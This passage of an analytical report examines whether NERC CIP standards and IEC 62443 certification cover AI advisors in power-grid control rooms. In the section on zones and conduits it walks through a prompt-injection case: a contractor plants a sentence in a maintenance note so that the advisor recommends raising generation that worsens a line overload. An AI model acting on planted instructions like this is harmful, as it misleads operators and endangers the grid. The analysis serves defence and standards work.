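The utility could also cite the guide by Bender and colleagues, which lets a company consider what operators could do within 15 minutes to avoid the harm. Their examples include changing the output of generators, switching equipment remotely and cutting off load. An operator who recognised bad advice could do any of these through the usual controls.

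Another objection is that "input to an operator" has no obvious limit. Operators also look at weather forecasts and spreadsheets, and few people would want to protect every computer that displays one as if it were a SCADA server. FERC reported NERC's view that whether a particular device falls under the standards depends on the "individual facts and circumstances" of its use.

The test assumes the misuse, which weakens the argument from "would". The question is what would happen if the advisor gave harmful advice when the operator needed good advice. NERC's guidelines don't settle whether the chance of the operator noticing that the advice is harmful should affect the answer, so a utility can treat the operator as a safeguard outside the system, while an auditor can treat the operator's trust as part of the harm.

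Bender and colleagues offer a way to decide between these views, although they were not writing about AI. They do not allow a company to count a system as mitigation for the risk that the same system poses. In their example, a company can't discount the loss of a substation's relays because an operator could open the breakers there, if those commands would pass through the same system, though action through a separate system at a neighbouring substation does count.

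To check the advisor's proposed change independently, an operator needs a source of information other than the advisor, such as a separate contingency analysis. The utility would need to show that operators have time to run this analysis during a real overload and that they actually do so, which depends partly on automation bias.

The case for including a live advisor is stronger than the case for excluding it. Exclusion is well supported only when operators don't use the output in real time, as in a trial where the utility records the recommendations and later compares them with the operators' decisions. Folkerth treats meters the same way. A meter that measures a generator's output for billing is not a BES Cyber Asset, as long as nobody uses it for real-time decisions.

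The command-drafting advisor more clearly falls under the standards. It provides input to an operator, and the sequence the operator approves then runs automatically, so it fits both parts of FERC's description. The procedure search tool usually falls outside the standards because most of its use is not urgent, but a utility would weaken that argument by telling operators to consult the tool during emergencies.

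| Advisor | If it is unavailable | If its output is harmful | Likely result of the 15-minute test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure search tool | The operator opens the manual | The operator may rely on a wrong rating or step | Usually outside; arguable if operators rely on it in emergencies |
| Live advisor | The operator uses the ordinary screens | The operator may make an overload worse within minutes | Probably inside; outside in a trial that does not inform decisions |
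| Command-drafting advisor | The operator enters the commands by hand | A single approval may open the wrong breaker | Inside |

NERC's statements about AI do not resolve the dispute. In its 2024 filing, NERC gives a "preliminary view" that AI could help with many tasks, including instant decisions about load and voltage. The filing concentrates on benefits, and NERC discloses in a footnote that it compiled the list partly from AI-generated material. In November 2024, NERC also published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. Neither document is a reliability standard, so neither can change the definition.

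A utility has a reason not to classify the server as a BES Cyber Asset, because doing so brings a long list of security controls. But wrongly leaving it out violates a requirement to which NERC assigns a high risk factor. Bender and colleagues recommend recording the devices that fail the test as well as those that meet it. For an advisor, a useful record would state who may use the advisor, for which decisions, and what they must check before acting.

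### Other ways into scope

A computer can also come under the CIP standards because of the network it is on. A Protected Cyber Asset is a device on the same protected network (NERC's "electronic security perimeter") as a BES Cyber System. It does not have to meet the 15-minute test, and it takes the impact rating of the highest-rated BES Cyber System on that network. NERC's examples include file servers and networked printers. A procedure search tool on a control centre's protected network would therefore be in scope, even if operators never used it in an emergency.

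The revised definitions in NERC's 2024 draft extend this to computers that share processors or memory. Many organisations run several virtual machines, which are software versions of a computer, on one physical server. If a utility ran its search tool on the same server as part of its SCADA system, the tool could become a Protected Cyber Asset even if no network connected them. The simplest way to avoid this is to use separate hardware on a separate network.

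An advisor can also fall under the standards because of the information it holds. NERC protects BES Cyber System Information, which someone could use to gain unauthorised access to a BES Cyber System or threaten its security. Examples include security procedures, collections of network addresses and network diagrams. A search tool that held only switching procedures might contain none of this, but one that indexed the engineering department's whole document store would probably contain some. Items such as device names don't count if they are harmless by themselves, but that is harder to argue when a tool can gather thousands of them into one answer.

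If a server holds this information, the utility must control access to it, which is difficult when the model runs in a vendor's cloud. Holding the information doesn't make the server a BES Cyber Asset.

An assistant for security staff could fall under the standards if it monitors or controls electronic access to a BES Cyber System. It would then belong to a separate category, Electronic Access Control or Monitoring Systems. A laptop that a technician connects directly to protected equipment for 30 days or less also has its own category, so a temporary connection would not by itself exempt an advisor on that laptop.

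Some advisors in the electricity industry fall entirely outside NERC's standards. The law behind the standards excludes facilities used for local distribution, although CIP-002 covers certain protection equipment that distribution companies own. CIP-002 exempts systems at nuclear stations that the NRC already regulates under a cybersecurity plan.

### What FERC decided in March 2026

FERC (2026) approved CIP-002-8 on 19 March 2026, along with CIP-002-7, which deals with virtual machines. CIP-002-8 changes the definition of a control centre and the criterion that separates medium from low impact at some control centres. It does not change the 15-minute test, which is in NERC's glossary. CIP-002-8 takes effect no earlier than CIP-002-7 and replaces it immediately. Until then, companies continue to use the older CIP-002-5.1a.

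The related draft definitions add virtual machines to the test but keep the phrase "unavailable, degraded, or misused", the 15-minute window and the rule on redundancy. The drafters removed the guidelines on situational awareness from the standard. These were never enforceable, so removing them does not take an advisor out of scope, but auditors and utilities now have less text to cite when they dispute whether one is in scope.

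CIP-002-8 can still affect an advisor's impact rating. Under the new definition, a company that owns transmission lines clearly has a control centre if it can control equipment at two or more locations through SCADA, even if another company has authority to direct operations. Some owners may therefore find that they have a control centre to classify, along with any advisor in it.

The new criterion gives a control centre points for each transmission line it monitors and controls, based on the line's voltage. A centre that is not already high impact becomes medium impact if its total exceeds 6,000. Previously, every transmission operator's control centre that was not high impact was medium. In the August 2024 draft, a line between 100 and 199 kilovolts is worth 250 points, and one between 200 and 299 kilovolts is worth 700. A centre with twenty 138-kilovolt lines and one 230-kilovolt line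 would have 5,700 points and be low impact. A second 230-kilovolt line would bring it to 6,400 and make it medium impact, unless an exclusion for local networks applied. Any advisor there that met the 15-minute test would also become medium impact.

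## What do NERC's security rules require when the model changes or runs in a cloud?

If a utility accepts that NERC's security rules cover its live advisor and runs the advisor in a high-impact control centre, the rules require the utility to control who can reach the advisor's server, what the server connects to and what software is on it. They don't require anyone to check that the advice is still sound after the model changes. If the model runs in a vendor's cloud, the utility probably can't comply, because the rules require evidence about machines it doesn't own or see.

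Most of these rules cover only high- and medium-impact systems. Low-impact systems have a shorter list in CIP-003.

### Access, connections, patches and purchasing

CIP-004 requires anyone who can log in to the server, or enter its room unescorted, to have security training, an authorisation based on their job and a background check that includes criminal history. An auditor would ask for the list of these people, which has to include any vendor engineers who can log in to install a new model. These requirements apply only to people, so if the advisor has its own account for reading SCADA data, that account falls under the authentication rules in CIP-007 instead. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026), a consultancy's post about AI and the CIP standards, suggests asking where an AI agent could inherit or extend a user's privileges. A live advisor only has to read measurements,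 so its account should not be able to operate a breaker.

The training that CIP-004 requires covers security, so an operator could complete it without learning that a language model can output a made-up line rating.

CIP-005 requires the utility to put the server inside an electronic security perimeter and to have a reason for every connection it permits across it. An auditor would want the reason for each of the advisor's connections, especially any to the internet. If the vendor's staff log in remotely, the utility must be able to see and disconnect their sessions. But prompt injection arrives through permitted connections, and a firewall can't distinguish a maintenance note containing a planted instruction from any other maintenance note.

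Under CIP-007, the utility must check for new security patches at least every 35 days, then, within another 35 days, install them or plan another way to reduce the risk. The software that runs a language model usually depends on many open-source packages, so this is laborious but familiar. A weakness in the model itself is harder to deal with. If a tester finds a phrase that makes the model ignore its instructions, the vendor's only fix may be a new model, which may also give different advice on other questions.

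CIP-007 also requires logs of logins, failed logins and detected malicious code. It doesn't require a record of the operator's question, the measurements the model received or its answer. The required logs might show that an operator logged in at 18:40 but not what the advisor recommended at 18:52. Ampyx Cyber asks whether utilities log prompts and vendor actions well enough to reconstruct an incident. Investigators would need that level of logging, which goes beyond the standard.

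CIP-013, which covers purchasing, requires the utility to have a plan for how its vendors will report security incidents and known vulnerabilities, and for how it will check that software is genuine. An auditor would ask whether the plan covers the company that trained the model as well as the company that sold the advisor. ISASecure, a certification body, argues that a supplier's IEC 62443 certificate can replace some of the evidence of compliance. A change in the model's advice is neither a security incident nor a vulnerability, so CIP-013 doesn't require the utility to ask for notice of it.

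### A vendor replaces the model overnight

On Monday evening the parallel line overloads, and the advisor recommends moving 80 megawatts of output from one power station to another. The vendor replaces the model overnight. On Tuesday the line overloads under the same conditions, but the advisor now recommends opening a breaker. The new advice may be as good, or it may overload a different line.

NERC's standard for changes like this is *CIP-010-4*, the version now in force. A utility must record a baseline configuration with five items, and a change to any of them triggers the rest of the procedure. The standard does not mention models, so the table below applies its wording to three things that can change an advisor's answers: the weights (the numbers a model learned in training), the system prompt (its standing instructions), and the documents it retrieves.

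| Item in the baseline | New weights | New system prompt | New retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system or firmware, with version | No | No | No |
| Commercial or open-source software, with version | Probably, if they come with a new version of the application; otherwise arguable | Only if it comes with a new version of the application | No |
| Custom software | Arguable, if the utility trained or adapted the model | Arguable, if the utility wrote it | No |
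| Network ports that other machines can reach | No | No | No |
| Security patches applied | Only if the vendor issues them as a patch | Only if the vendor issues it as a patch | No |

If the model runs in the vendor's cloud, every entry becomes "no", because nothing on the utility's own computers has changed.

The dispute over weights is about whether they count as software. A utility could treat them as data, like the stored manuals, because they do nothing until a program loads them. An auditor could respond by citing NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024), which also preserves the reasoning behind the current version of the standard. The drafters wanted the baseline to cover applications that a utility installed intentionally, and they counted scripts written for local use as custom software. A utility that buys an advisor installs its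 model intentionally. Counting the weights as software is the better reading, but the document isn't binding, and a baseline that lists only a product's name and version would miss new weights delivered under the old version number.

The baseline has a similar gap for older equipment. NERC's draft *Implementation Guidance for Reliability Standard CIP-010-4* (2020) includes a sample baseline for a protective relay that consists of a firmware version and four patches. It leaves out the current and time delay that determine when the relay opens its breaker. This matters less for relays because other NERC standards cover protection settings. No comparable standard covers an advisor's recommendations, unless the utility uses them in its real-time assessments.

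### What the utility must do, and what it can prove

If the new model counts as a change to the baseline, the utility must authorise and document it. Beforehand, it must identify which CIP-005 and CIP-007 security controls the change could affect, and afterwards it must check that they still work. It has 30 days to update the baseline. For a high-impact system, it must also test the change first, where technically feasible, either in a test environment or carefully in the live one.

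The tests cover only security controls. A tester has to confirm that the new model hasn't opened a network port or disabled the logs. Nothing requires the tester to ask the model about an overloaded line, so a utility could complete every step and still put into service a model that recommends the wrong breaker.

Before installing commercial or open-source software, the utility must also verify who supplied it and that nobody has altered it, if the supplier provides a way to do so. This check doesn't apply to custom software. A utility that downloaded an open model, adapted it and recorded the result as custom could therefore argue that it had no duty to verify the original model.

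In the overnight example, the vendor acted without the utility's authorisation. For high-impact systems, the utility must check for changes to the baseline at least every 35 days, so an unauthorised model could advise operators for up to five weeks before a required check. If the baseline doesn't include the model's weights, the check may never find the change. *A Tale of Two Baselines* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2025) contrasts this configuration baseline, required by CIP-010-4, with the baseline of network behaviour used in CIP-015-1. A new model that exchanged the same kind of traffic with the same machines would look normal against the network baseline too.

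The evidence a utility can show an auditor depends on where the model runs. If the weights are on its own server, the utility can provide the change request, the vendor's release notes, both versions of the system prompt and the results of its security tests. It can also compute a hash of each weights file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, to prove which model was running. With some extra effort, it could put the same few hundred questions to the old and new models and record where the answers differ. It could not show which change in the weights led to a particular recommendation, or that the advice is unchanged on questions nobody tested.

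When a vendor hosts the model, the utility has only its own logs and whatever the vendor chose to send. The utility can't compute a hash of the model file because it doesn't have it. If the vendor has retired the version that answered a query, the utility can't rerun the query on it.

### The new version drops the baseline

CIP-010-5 will replace the current text. It is one of 11 standards that FERC approved in March 2026 to accommodate virtual machines, in its *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). They take effect on 1 July 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026). Utilities can adopt them early, either 6, 12 or 18 months after FERC's order took effect. The order took effect on 26 May 2026, according to the Federal Register, so the first early adoption date was in late November 2026.

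*CIP-010-5*, the new version of NERC's standard, requires a utility to authorise changes that "alter the behavior of one or more cyber security controls" serving CIP-005 or CIP-007. It no longer requires a baseline configuration. A list of what someone installed on a particular server is less useful now that software moves between machines automatically.

"Behavior" here refers to the behavior of a security control, such as a firewall or a password policy, not that of the language model. The drafters explain that changing how antivirus software gets its updates would count, while regular updates to its list of known threats would not. By the same reasoning, new weights that changed only the model's advice would fall outside the rule. An auditor could point out that CIP-010-5 gives software updates as an example of changes that may alter a control. But the utility defines which changes count,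 so it can leave out a model update more easily than before. The check on the supplier, however, gets stronger because it now covers any software, including custom software.

The new standards also let a utility depart from some requirements "per system capability", meaning when its system cannot meet them. NERC's example is a "black box" device that the user can barely configure, and a utility might claim the same exception for a sealed advisor that cannot report changes to its software. FERC was concerned that utilities would grant themselves exceptions without regulators' knowledge. It ordered NERC to set criteria for exceptions, including a duty to reduce the risk in some other way, and to make utilities report each one.

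### Why the rules fit hosted models badly

A utility starts its CIP compliance by listing its Cyber Assets, which are all devices. A cloud service typically sends each request to whichever machine is free. The utility can't list those machines, record their patches or name the people who can enter the building. Folkerth (2026), in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services*, concludes that device-based standards cannot be applied to cloud services. He is on the team drafting new rules for the cloud, but was giving his own views.

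No CIP standard bans the cloud outright, but *New Technology Enablement and Field Testing* (2024), from a NERC subcommittee, reports that people widely view cloud use as "simply disallowed, even if indirectly". Part of the difficulty is that utilities are responsible for all the evidence in an audit. NERC's audits generally don't let them rely on a cloud provider's certificates, as the payment card industry's security standard often does. Energy Central's post *NERC CIP* treats what evidence providers could supply as one of the main unsettled questions.

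A utility might try to avoid the problem by listing only the control room computer that displays the advice. That computer's baseline would list an operating system and a web browser, and stay accurate however often the vendor changed the model. An auditor could object that the vendor's servers are programmable electronic devices too, and that someone who misused them could cause the same harm within 15 minutes.

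Some control centres already run in the cloud. Folkerth mentions smaller companies that control their generators this way and are now growing past 1,500 megawatts, the threshold for medium impact. They will face rules their systems were not built to meet. The new virtual machine standards won't help them much. GE Vernova, which makes grid equipment, asked FERC to address cloud deployment in the March order, but FERC declined because the issue was outside the scope of that proceeding.

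### Protected information may go to the cloud

The rules are more accommodating for BES Cyber System Information, such as network diagrams that would help an attacker. CIP-011 requires a utility to identify and protect this information, and CIP-004 requires it to authorise anyone who can access it. Neither requirement depends on the utility owning the computer that stores the information. In *Grid Transformation*, Mejia of Texas RE, one of NERC's regional bodies, identifies these two standards as the ones that apply to such information in the cloud. NERC has also proposed retiring its 2019 audit guide on protected information because later revisions made it outdated, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter September 2026* (2026).

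A procedure search tool that holds protected information can therefore run in a cloud today, as long as it doesn't meet the 15-minute test. An auditor would ask who at the vendor can read the documents and users' questions, whether the vendor keeps them or trains models on them, and how it deletes them. Encryption only partly addresses these concerns. A utility can encrypt its stored files and keep the key, but the vendor's computers normally have to process the text unencrypted for the model to produce an answer.

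The tool could also leak information inside the utility. If it searches every document for every employee, someone may receive a passage from a diagram they aren't authorized to open. The tool has to apply each user's permissions when it searches.

### The proposed 100 series

NERC's cloud project first tried to fit hosted services into the existing standards by adding one new standard, CIP-016. Folkerth reports that by August 2025 the drafters had decided this needed too many changes, and they began a separate set numbered from CIP-102 upwards. A utility would have to use the new set for any system with a cloud component. It could keep the existing standards for its other systems or use the new set for everything.

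The 100 series would set objectives and let the utility choose how to meet them. The utility would describe its method in a system security plan. For an advisor, the plan might call for the vendor to give 30 days' notice of a new model and keep the old one available, and the utility would need those promises in its contract. In *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis expects compliance to depend heavily on what contracts oblige providers to do, preserve and disclose, and it includes transparency about changes among the terms a utility may need.

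In July 2026 the drafters published four of the standards for informal comment until 21 August. The four cover system classification, governance, system protection and supply chains, according to *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026), a guide from the training company HSI. None of them is mainly about change control, so it is too early to tell how the new set would treat an overnight change of model.

The drafts replace the BES Cyber System with "BES Cyber Services and Systems" (BCSS). A BCSS is one or more "cyber services or systems", wherever they run, whose loss or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. This fits a hosted advisor much better, because the utility can identify the service without finding the machine it runs on. It is unclear whether the definition covers harm that an operator causes by following bad advice.

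In *Back to the “Definitions Wars”?*, Tom Alrich, who has blogged about the CIP standards since 2013, objects that the drafters have not defined "cyber service" or "system". An earlier team left "programmable" and "routable" undefined because it thought everyone knew what they meant. Utilities and auditors then argued about both words for years before settling on an unwritten understanding. With BCSS, he warns, one auditor might treat a product as a single service while another counts each of its hundreds of software components separately. An advisor could be one service, or its model, search index, filter and document store could each be a service with its own paperwork. Alrich wants the drafters to define both terms or drop "service" altogether.

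The objection is a good one, and the drafters can still act on it before the ballot. But defining those two words would not settle the argument about advice. Alrich thinks hosted software has a real-time effect on the grid only if it connects directly to a sensor or actuator. That would exclude a live advisor that receives its data through SCADA and reports to a person, although FERC describes the existing test as including systems that give input to operators.

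None of the new standards is in force or likely to be soon. The drafters had aimed for a first ballot in September 2026. HSI still expected one later in the year, but Alrich reports that the team has conceded it will not happen before early 2027. Morgan Lewis gives the project's target completion date as the end of 2027. Alrich doubts that utilities will use the standards before 2030.

### Testing an advisor in a live control room

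Until then, a utility that wants to try a hosted advisor in real operations has few options. NERC can waive requirements for a field test, but only as part of a project to write or change a standard. *New Technology Enablement and Field Testing* points out that this limits the value of field tests for new technologies. It is often unclear whether a new technology complies with the rules, or the technology seems impossible to audit, so years pass without anyone proposing a project.

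The paper proposes a programme called RETINA, in which NERC's regional bodies would coordinate voluntary trials with set goals and durations, and with temporary waivers or special audits where necessary. It lists language models among the technologies that might benefit, although its examples are predicting demand, allocating resources and serving customers, not advising on breakers. RETINA is only a concept, and each regional body would decide whether to adopt it. It would suit advisors well because a trial could measure the advice itself, which the security rules don't do.

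### A model on site with fixed weights

The simplest way to comply now is to run the model on the utility's own server inside the perimeter, with weights that change only when the utility decides. The utility can list and patch the server, live grid data stays in the building, and no vendor employee needs standing access. The utility can also keep every old model to rerun disputed queries, and build a test environment with the same model so that its tests better predict how the advisor will perform in service.

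Running the model on site limits the utility to models whose owners will hand over the weights, and the utility has to maintain the hardware and software itself. Folkerth sees a similar problem with security software, whose on-site versions are becoming less capable and more expensive than the hosted ones.

Fixed weights also don't guarantee correct advice. The model can still invent a rating, and its answer can still depend on how the operator words the question. Any hidden flaw it arrived with remains. A matching hash proves that the utility received the file the supplier published, but NERC warns that such checks do not detect malicious code that was already in the software when the supplier computed the hash.

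The text the model reads keeps changing too. Engineers revise manuals and contractors add work orders every day, and the baseline covers none of this. Even if a utility never changes its model, the advice can change when someone uploads a new switching procedure. The utility can manage this by treating the document store like software, with a named person approving each addition and a dated copy kept of every version. CIP-010 doesn't require that, and it would be hard to do for an advisor that also reads free-text maintenance notes as they arrive.

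## What does IEC 62443 certification show about an advisor?

An IEC 62443 certificate is good evidence that an advisor's supplier develops software carefully, or that the product can control access, detect tampering and accept patches, but not that the advice is correct. The series also concentrates on guarding the paths between networks, but a bad recommendation can get from a contractor's maintenance note to a circuit breaker using only paths the owner has approved.

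IEC 62443 began in industrial automation. According to the IEC, the energy sector has since adopted it because it offers a method for securing field equipment. Suppliers usually seek a certificate because buyers ask for one.

### Who does what, and what a certifier examines

IEC 62443 divides the work among three roles. The asset owner runs the plant and needs a security programme under part 2-1. The integrator connects products into a working system, and part 2-4 covers how integrators and maintenance contractors do their jobs. The product supplier makes the hardware or software and follows parts 4-1 and 4-2. If a refinery buys a live advisor, the refinery is the owner, the engineering firm that connects it to the alarms is the integrator, and the software company is the supplier.

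The company that trained the underlying language model may have no role in the certification. Part 4-1 would treat the model as an externally provided component and make the advisor's supplier responsible for the model's security risks. The supplier can read an open-source library's code and follow reports of vulnerabilities, but it can't read a model's weights in the same way and rarely sees the training data.

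Certification bodies such as ISASecure issue separate certificates for different parts of the IEC 62443 series. A part 4-1 certificate covers a supplier's development process, including how it models threats, reviews code, tests for weaknesses and handles reports of flaws. A part 4-2 certificate covers a component, such as a software application or a network device. A part 3-3 certificate covers a system of components that work together. According to the International Society of Automation, ISASecure has also announced a scheme called ACSSA for assessing a whole industrial control system against the series.

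An advisor sold on its own would probably be a software application under part 4-2. But if a brochure advertises "IEC 62443 certification", an assessor may have examined the advisor itself or only how its supplier writes software.

Parts 3-3 and 4-2 group their technical demands under seven foundational requirements. The table applies each of them to a live advisor.

| Foundational requirement | What an assessor would look for | What could still go wrong |
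|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | People and programs prove who they are before connecting | A genuine contractor writes a false note |
| Use control | The advisor's account can read measurements but not operate equipment | The operator, who can operate equipment, follows bad advice |
| System integrity | The software detects altered files and rejects malformed inputs | A well-formed sentence is false |
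| Data confidentiality | The product protects plant data from people who shouldn't see it | The model misreads the data |
| Restricted data flow | Data moves between networks only where the owner permits it | Planted text uses a permitted path |
| Timely response to events | Security staff can read the logs and monitor for attacks | The model invents a line rating with no attack to detect |
| Resource availability | The advisor survives a flood of traffic, and staff can restore it from a backup | The advisor is running normally and is wrong |

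### The four security levels

The security level (SL), which runs from 1 to 4, determines how strict each foundational requirement is. Each level describes the attacker that a system should resist, so the levels resemble the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508 only in their numbering. The definitions below come from *Security Lifecycles*, a paper by the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance (ISAGCA), an industry group. The examples in the last column come from *IEC 62443 Standard* by Schneider Electric, which sells control equipment. They are an interpretation, not part of the definitions.

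| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or coincidental violation | – | – | – | Someone who makes a mistake |
| SL 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low | A lone hacker or cybercriminal |
| SL 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control systems | Moderate | A terrorist or hacktivist group |
| SL 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control systems | High | A nation state |

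An owner sets a target level for each part of the plant, which can differ for each foundational requirement, such as 3 for integrity and 1 for confidentiality. A product's capability level is what it can provide when properly configured, and the achieved level is what the installed system actually provides. A component certificate covers only capability. If an advisor supports two-factor login but the plant never turns it on, the certificate is still valid, but the plant doesn't get that protection.

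### Putting the advisors into zones

The owner also uses part 3-2 to map the plant's networks as zones and conduits. A zone is a group of assets with the same security needs, and a conduit is a controlled communication path between zones. The owner then assesses the risks to each zone and sets its target security levels.

The procedure search tool is easy to place because it doesn't need a conduit to the control zone. It can run in a business zone beside the document store, and operators can use it from an office computer.

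For the live advisor, suppose the utility with the overloaded line keeps its SCADA servers and operators' screens in a control zone and puts the model in a separate advisory zone. A one-way gateway carries alarms and measurements from the control zone to the model, an approach that CISA and its partners recommend. Another conduit brings manuals and maintenance notes from the business zone. The advice appears on its own screen in the control room, which belongs to the advisory zone even though it stands next to the SCADA screens.

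This is a good design. An attacker who took over the model's server could not send a command to a breaker, because the gateway has no return path.

But suppose someone with a contractor's account adds a sentence to a maintenance note, saying that when this line overloads, the advisor should recommend raising output at the eastern power station. That station's power flows through the line, so raising its output would worsen the overload. The note reaches the advisory zone through a permitted conduit, in the normal format, from a user who is allowed to write notes. The advisor retrieves it and makes the recommendation. The operator reads the recommendation and enters the change in the SCADA system with their own login, so the SCADA log records it as an authorised change.

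So the operator has carried the recommendation from the advisory zone back to the control zone, although the gateway blocks data from going that way. Because the zone map has no conduit in that direction, it has no obvious place for a check.

Part 3-2 requires the owner to identify threats and their consequences, and the owner could include "operator acts on manipulated advice" among them. The owner could then require operators to run a separate contingency analysis before making a change the advisor recommends. I expect a good security engineer would think of this, but an owner who didn't could still have a correct map and certified components.

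Part 3-3 does cover one way that messages to people can be dangerous. It has a requirement about blocking general-purpose messages between people, such as email, from outside the control system. This mainly guards against malware and leaked information, and a text-only screen in another zone avoids both.

The command-drafting advisor needs a conduit into the control zone because its sequence has to get there to run, so the utility can no longer rely on a one-way gateway alone. IEC 62443 then gives an assessor much more to examine, such as which program may send a sequence, whether anyone altered it on the way and whether an operator approved it. As with NERC's 15-minute test, the standard best covers the advisor that can do the most damage. But if a draft names breaker 21 instead of breaker 12, these checks will not catch the error when both breakers exist and the operator has permission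 to open either.

### Do the integrity requirements already cover manipulated inputs?

A supplier could object that this underrates the standard. One of its seven foundational requirements, system integrity, includes input validation. Part 3-3 requires a control system to validate the syntax and content of inputs that it uses for process control or that directly affect its actions. A planted instruction is a bad input, so perhaps a certified product should already reject it.

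The objection is partly right. Validation can reject a negative line current or a temperature that no sensor could measure. Other integrity requirements cover data altered in transit and unauthorised changes to stored files. If an attacker broke into the document store and changed a rating in a manual, a product that met these requirements should help to detect the change.

Validation is much weaker against false data that looks normal. If a power line is carrying 1,120 amps and a tampered sensor reports 990, both numbers are plausible. Comparing the reading with those from neighbouring sensors might expose the tampering, but that takes a model of the grid as well as a range check.

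Text is even harder to check, because malicious sentences have no distinctive syntax. A supplier can add a filter that catches some instructions addressed to the model. But switching procedures consist largely of instructions, so a filter strict enough to block "raise output at the eastern station" would also block much of the procedure manual.

The scope is also open to dispute. The wording covers inputs that *directly* affect the control system's actions, so a supplier that wanted a narrow assessment could argue that it excludes a maintenance note, which affects them only through a model and then a person. But part 4-2 applies similar wording to a component's own actions, and the advisor is a component whose only action is writing recommendations, so I think the note should count. Validation would still have to recognise that the note is harmful.

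The supplier has a better argument in Part 4-1, which requires a threat model of the product and tests of the defences against those threats. Prompt injection is a well-known threat to language models, so a competent supplier should include it in the threat model, and a competent assessor should ask for the test results. A buyer can ask for them too. The results would be useful because they would show how the advisor handled the attacks the testers tried, but they would fall far short of proving that it will resist new ones.

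None of this applies to errors that occur without an attacker. Belliardi (2026), in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, quotes a draft of the new part 1-1, which defines security as freedom from unauthorised access and from "unauthorized or accidental change, destruction or loss". An advisor is still secure by this definition when its model invents a rating, because nobody has gained unauthorised access and the manual is unchanged.

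### What ISA and the IEC have said about AI

ISA's (2025) position paper *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*, published in November, presents IEC 62443 as a flexible and comprehensive foundation for securing control systems that use AI, according to ISAGCA's *ISA's New Position Paper Offers Stance on Industrial AI*. It also recommends including controls for model drift, bias and manipulation from the start. "Foundation" is a fair word if buyers understand it as a starting point. The series has no test for drift or bias, so someone still has to develop those tests.

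The alliance's most detailed work on AI is *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing based on research by Tim Roxey, formerly NERC's chief security officer. A working group of suppliers, including ABB, Honeywell, Rockwell Automation and Schneider Electric, supported the research. The briefing is not an official ISA position.

The suppliers wanted a "bright line" beyond which generative AI may not act by itself. They distinguish generative AI from conventional machine learning, which they believe can be deterministic and therefore testable. In the most critical systems, which include high-impact systems under CIP-002, conventional machine learning may act autonomously, but generative AI may only guide the operator, who decides as a "command broker". In medium-impact systems, generative AI may suggest specific actions, but the operator still decides. In low-impact systems, it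 may take limited actions by itself. The briefing calls for extensive testing at every level and for red-teaming, in which testers imitate attackers, at the top two.

All three example advisors are permitted because a person makes the decision in each case. The briefing applies the same reasoning to a hypothetical tool for a nuclear station's shift technical advisor, an engineer who supports the control room operators. The tool could assess live plant data and rank risks, but not act automatically. The briefing sets no pass mark for the testing and does not specify how thoroughly the command broker must check the advice.

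In one of the briefing's examples, Jim manages electric vehicle chargers and other small resources on a distribution grid. His AI assistant advises him to set the chargers' limits according to a machine learning forecast. He does, but the forecast is wrong, so the chargers draw too much power and the overloaded feeder disconnects. The power goes out even though both of the suppliers' safeguards are present. The forecast comes from a support vector machine, a conventional statistical method of the kind that the briefing considers testable, and a person makes the final decision. The suppliers sensibly propose connecting Jim's software to live SCADA data and adding software checks, but these remedies have little to do with the bright line.

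The IEC's work on the series has so far focused on other topics. The IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025), published in December as part 1-6, applies the series to the Industrial Internet of Things, meaning industrial equipment connected to internet services. It could help an owner work out where a hosted advisor fits. In the same month, ISA published part 2-2, a technical report on how asset owners can manage day-to-day cyber risk.

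Belliardi, secretary of the IEC committee responsible for IEC 62443, listed 11 further parts in progress in May 2026, including new editions of parts 3-3, 4-1 and 4-2. None of the 11 has AI in its title. But the committee has a group on AI in industrial automation, and another is drafting a separate series, IEC 63718, on industrial software agents.

Speaking for himself and not the committee, Belliardi says that AI products must still meet the current standards but that AI strains the assumptions behind them. Traditional security relies on reproducing incidents and on patches that fix one component, and neither may be possible with a language model. He thinks security standards for manufacturing systems that rely heavily on AI are more urgent than the equivalent work on functional safety, and further behind. That is a striking admission from someone in his position, and I think it describes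 the series more accurately than ISA's position paper does.

### Do the security levels still work when AI makes attacks cheap?

The security levels are based on the assumption that an attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation rise together. This used to be reasonable, because attacking a control system took expensive specialists and only a determined group would pay for them.

An attacker who uses AI may not have all these qualities at the same level. Someone with little money and only a passing interest in a water plant could use a model with a specialist's skills. Their resources and motivation would place them at level 2, but their means and skills would place them at level 3 or above.

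AI is very likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but probably won't change what they want, according to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In tests described in the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run, at a median cost of $168. However, the model's safeguards were off, there were no active defenders, and a setup error gave it extra starting access.

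Safeguards may not keep such skills scarce for long, because anyone can download an open-weight model and try to remove its safeguards. According to the AI Security Institute, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber skills in 2025. The institute has since measured smaller gaps, but it warns that these measurements don't predict whether open models will match the best models' more recent jumps.

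To damage a plant, an attacker must understand the physical process as well as break into the company network, which is why level 3 refers to skills with industrial control systems. But British officials don't expect the need for this knowledge to hold attackers back for long. The headline warning in the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) is of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

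The levels are still useful as lists of security functions. A product certified at level 2 has the same functions as before, and they still stop the same attacks. But it is becoming unreliable to assume that level 2 is enough because only a lone criminal would bother to attack. Part 3-2 already lets owners set target levels according to risk, so they can raise them without waiting for a new edition. Replacing equipment that can't meet the new target is harder because OT stays in service for so long.

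Raising the target security level would better protect the advisor's server against a break-in. It would help much less against the planted maintenance note, which requires a contractor's login and one plausible sentence. Someone with level 2 skills could write the note, and the extra controls at level 4 might not stop it.

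## Can an advisor be given a safety integrity level under IEC 61508?

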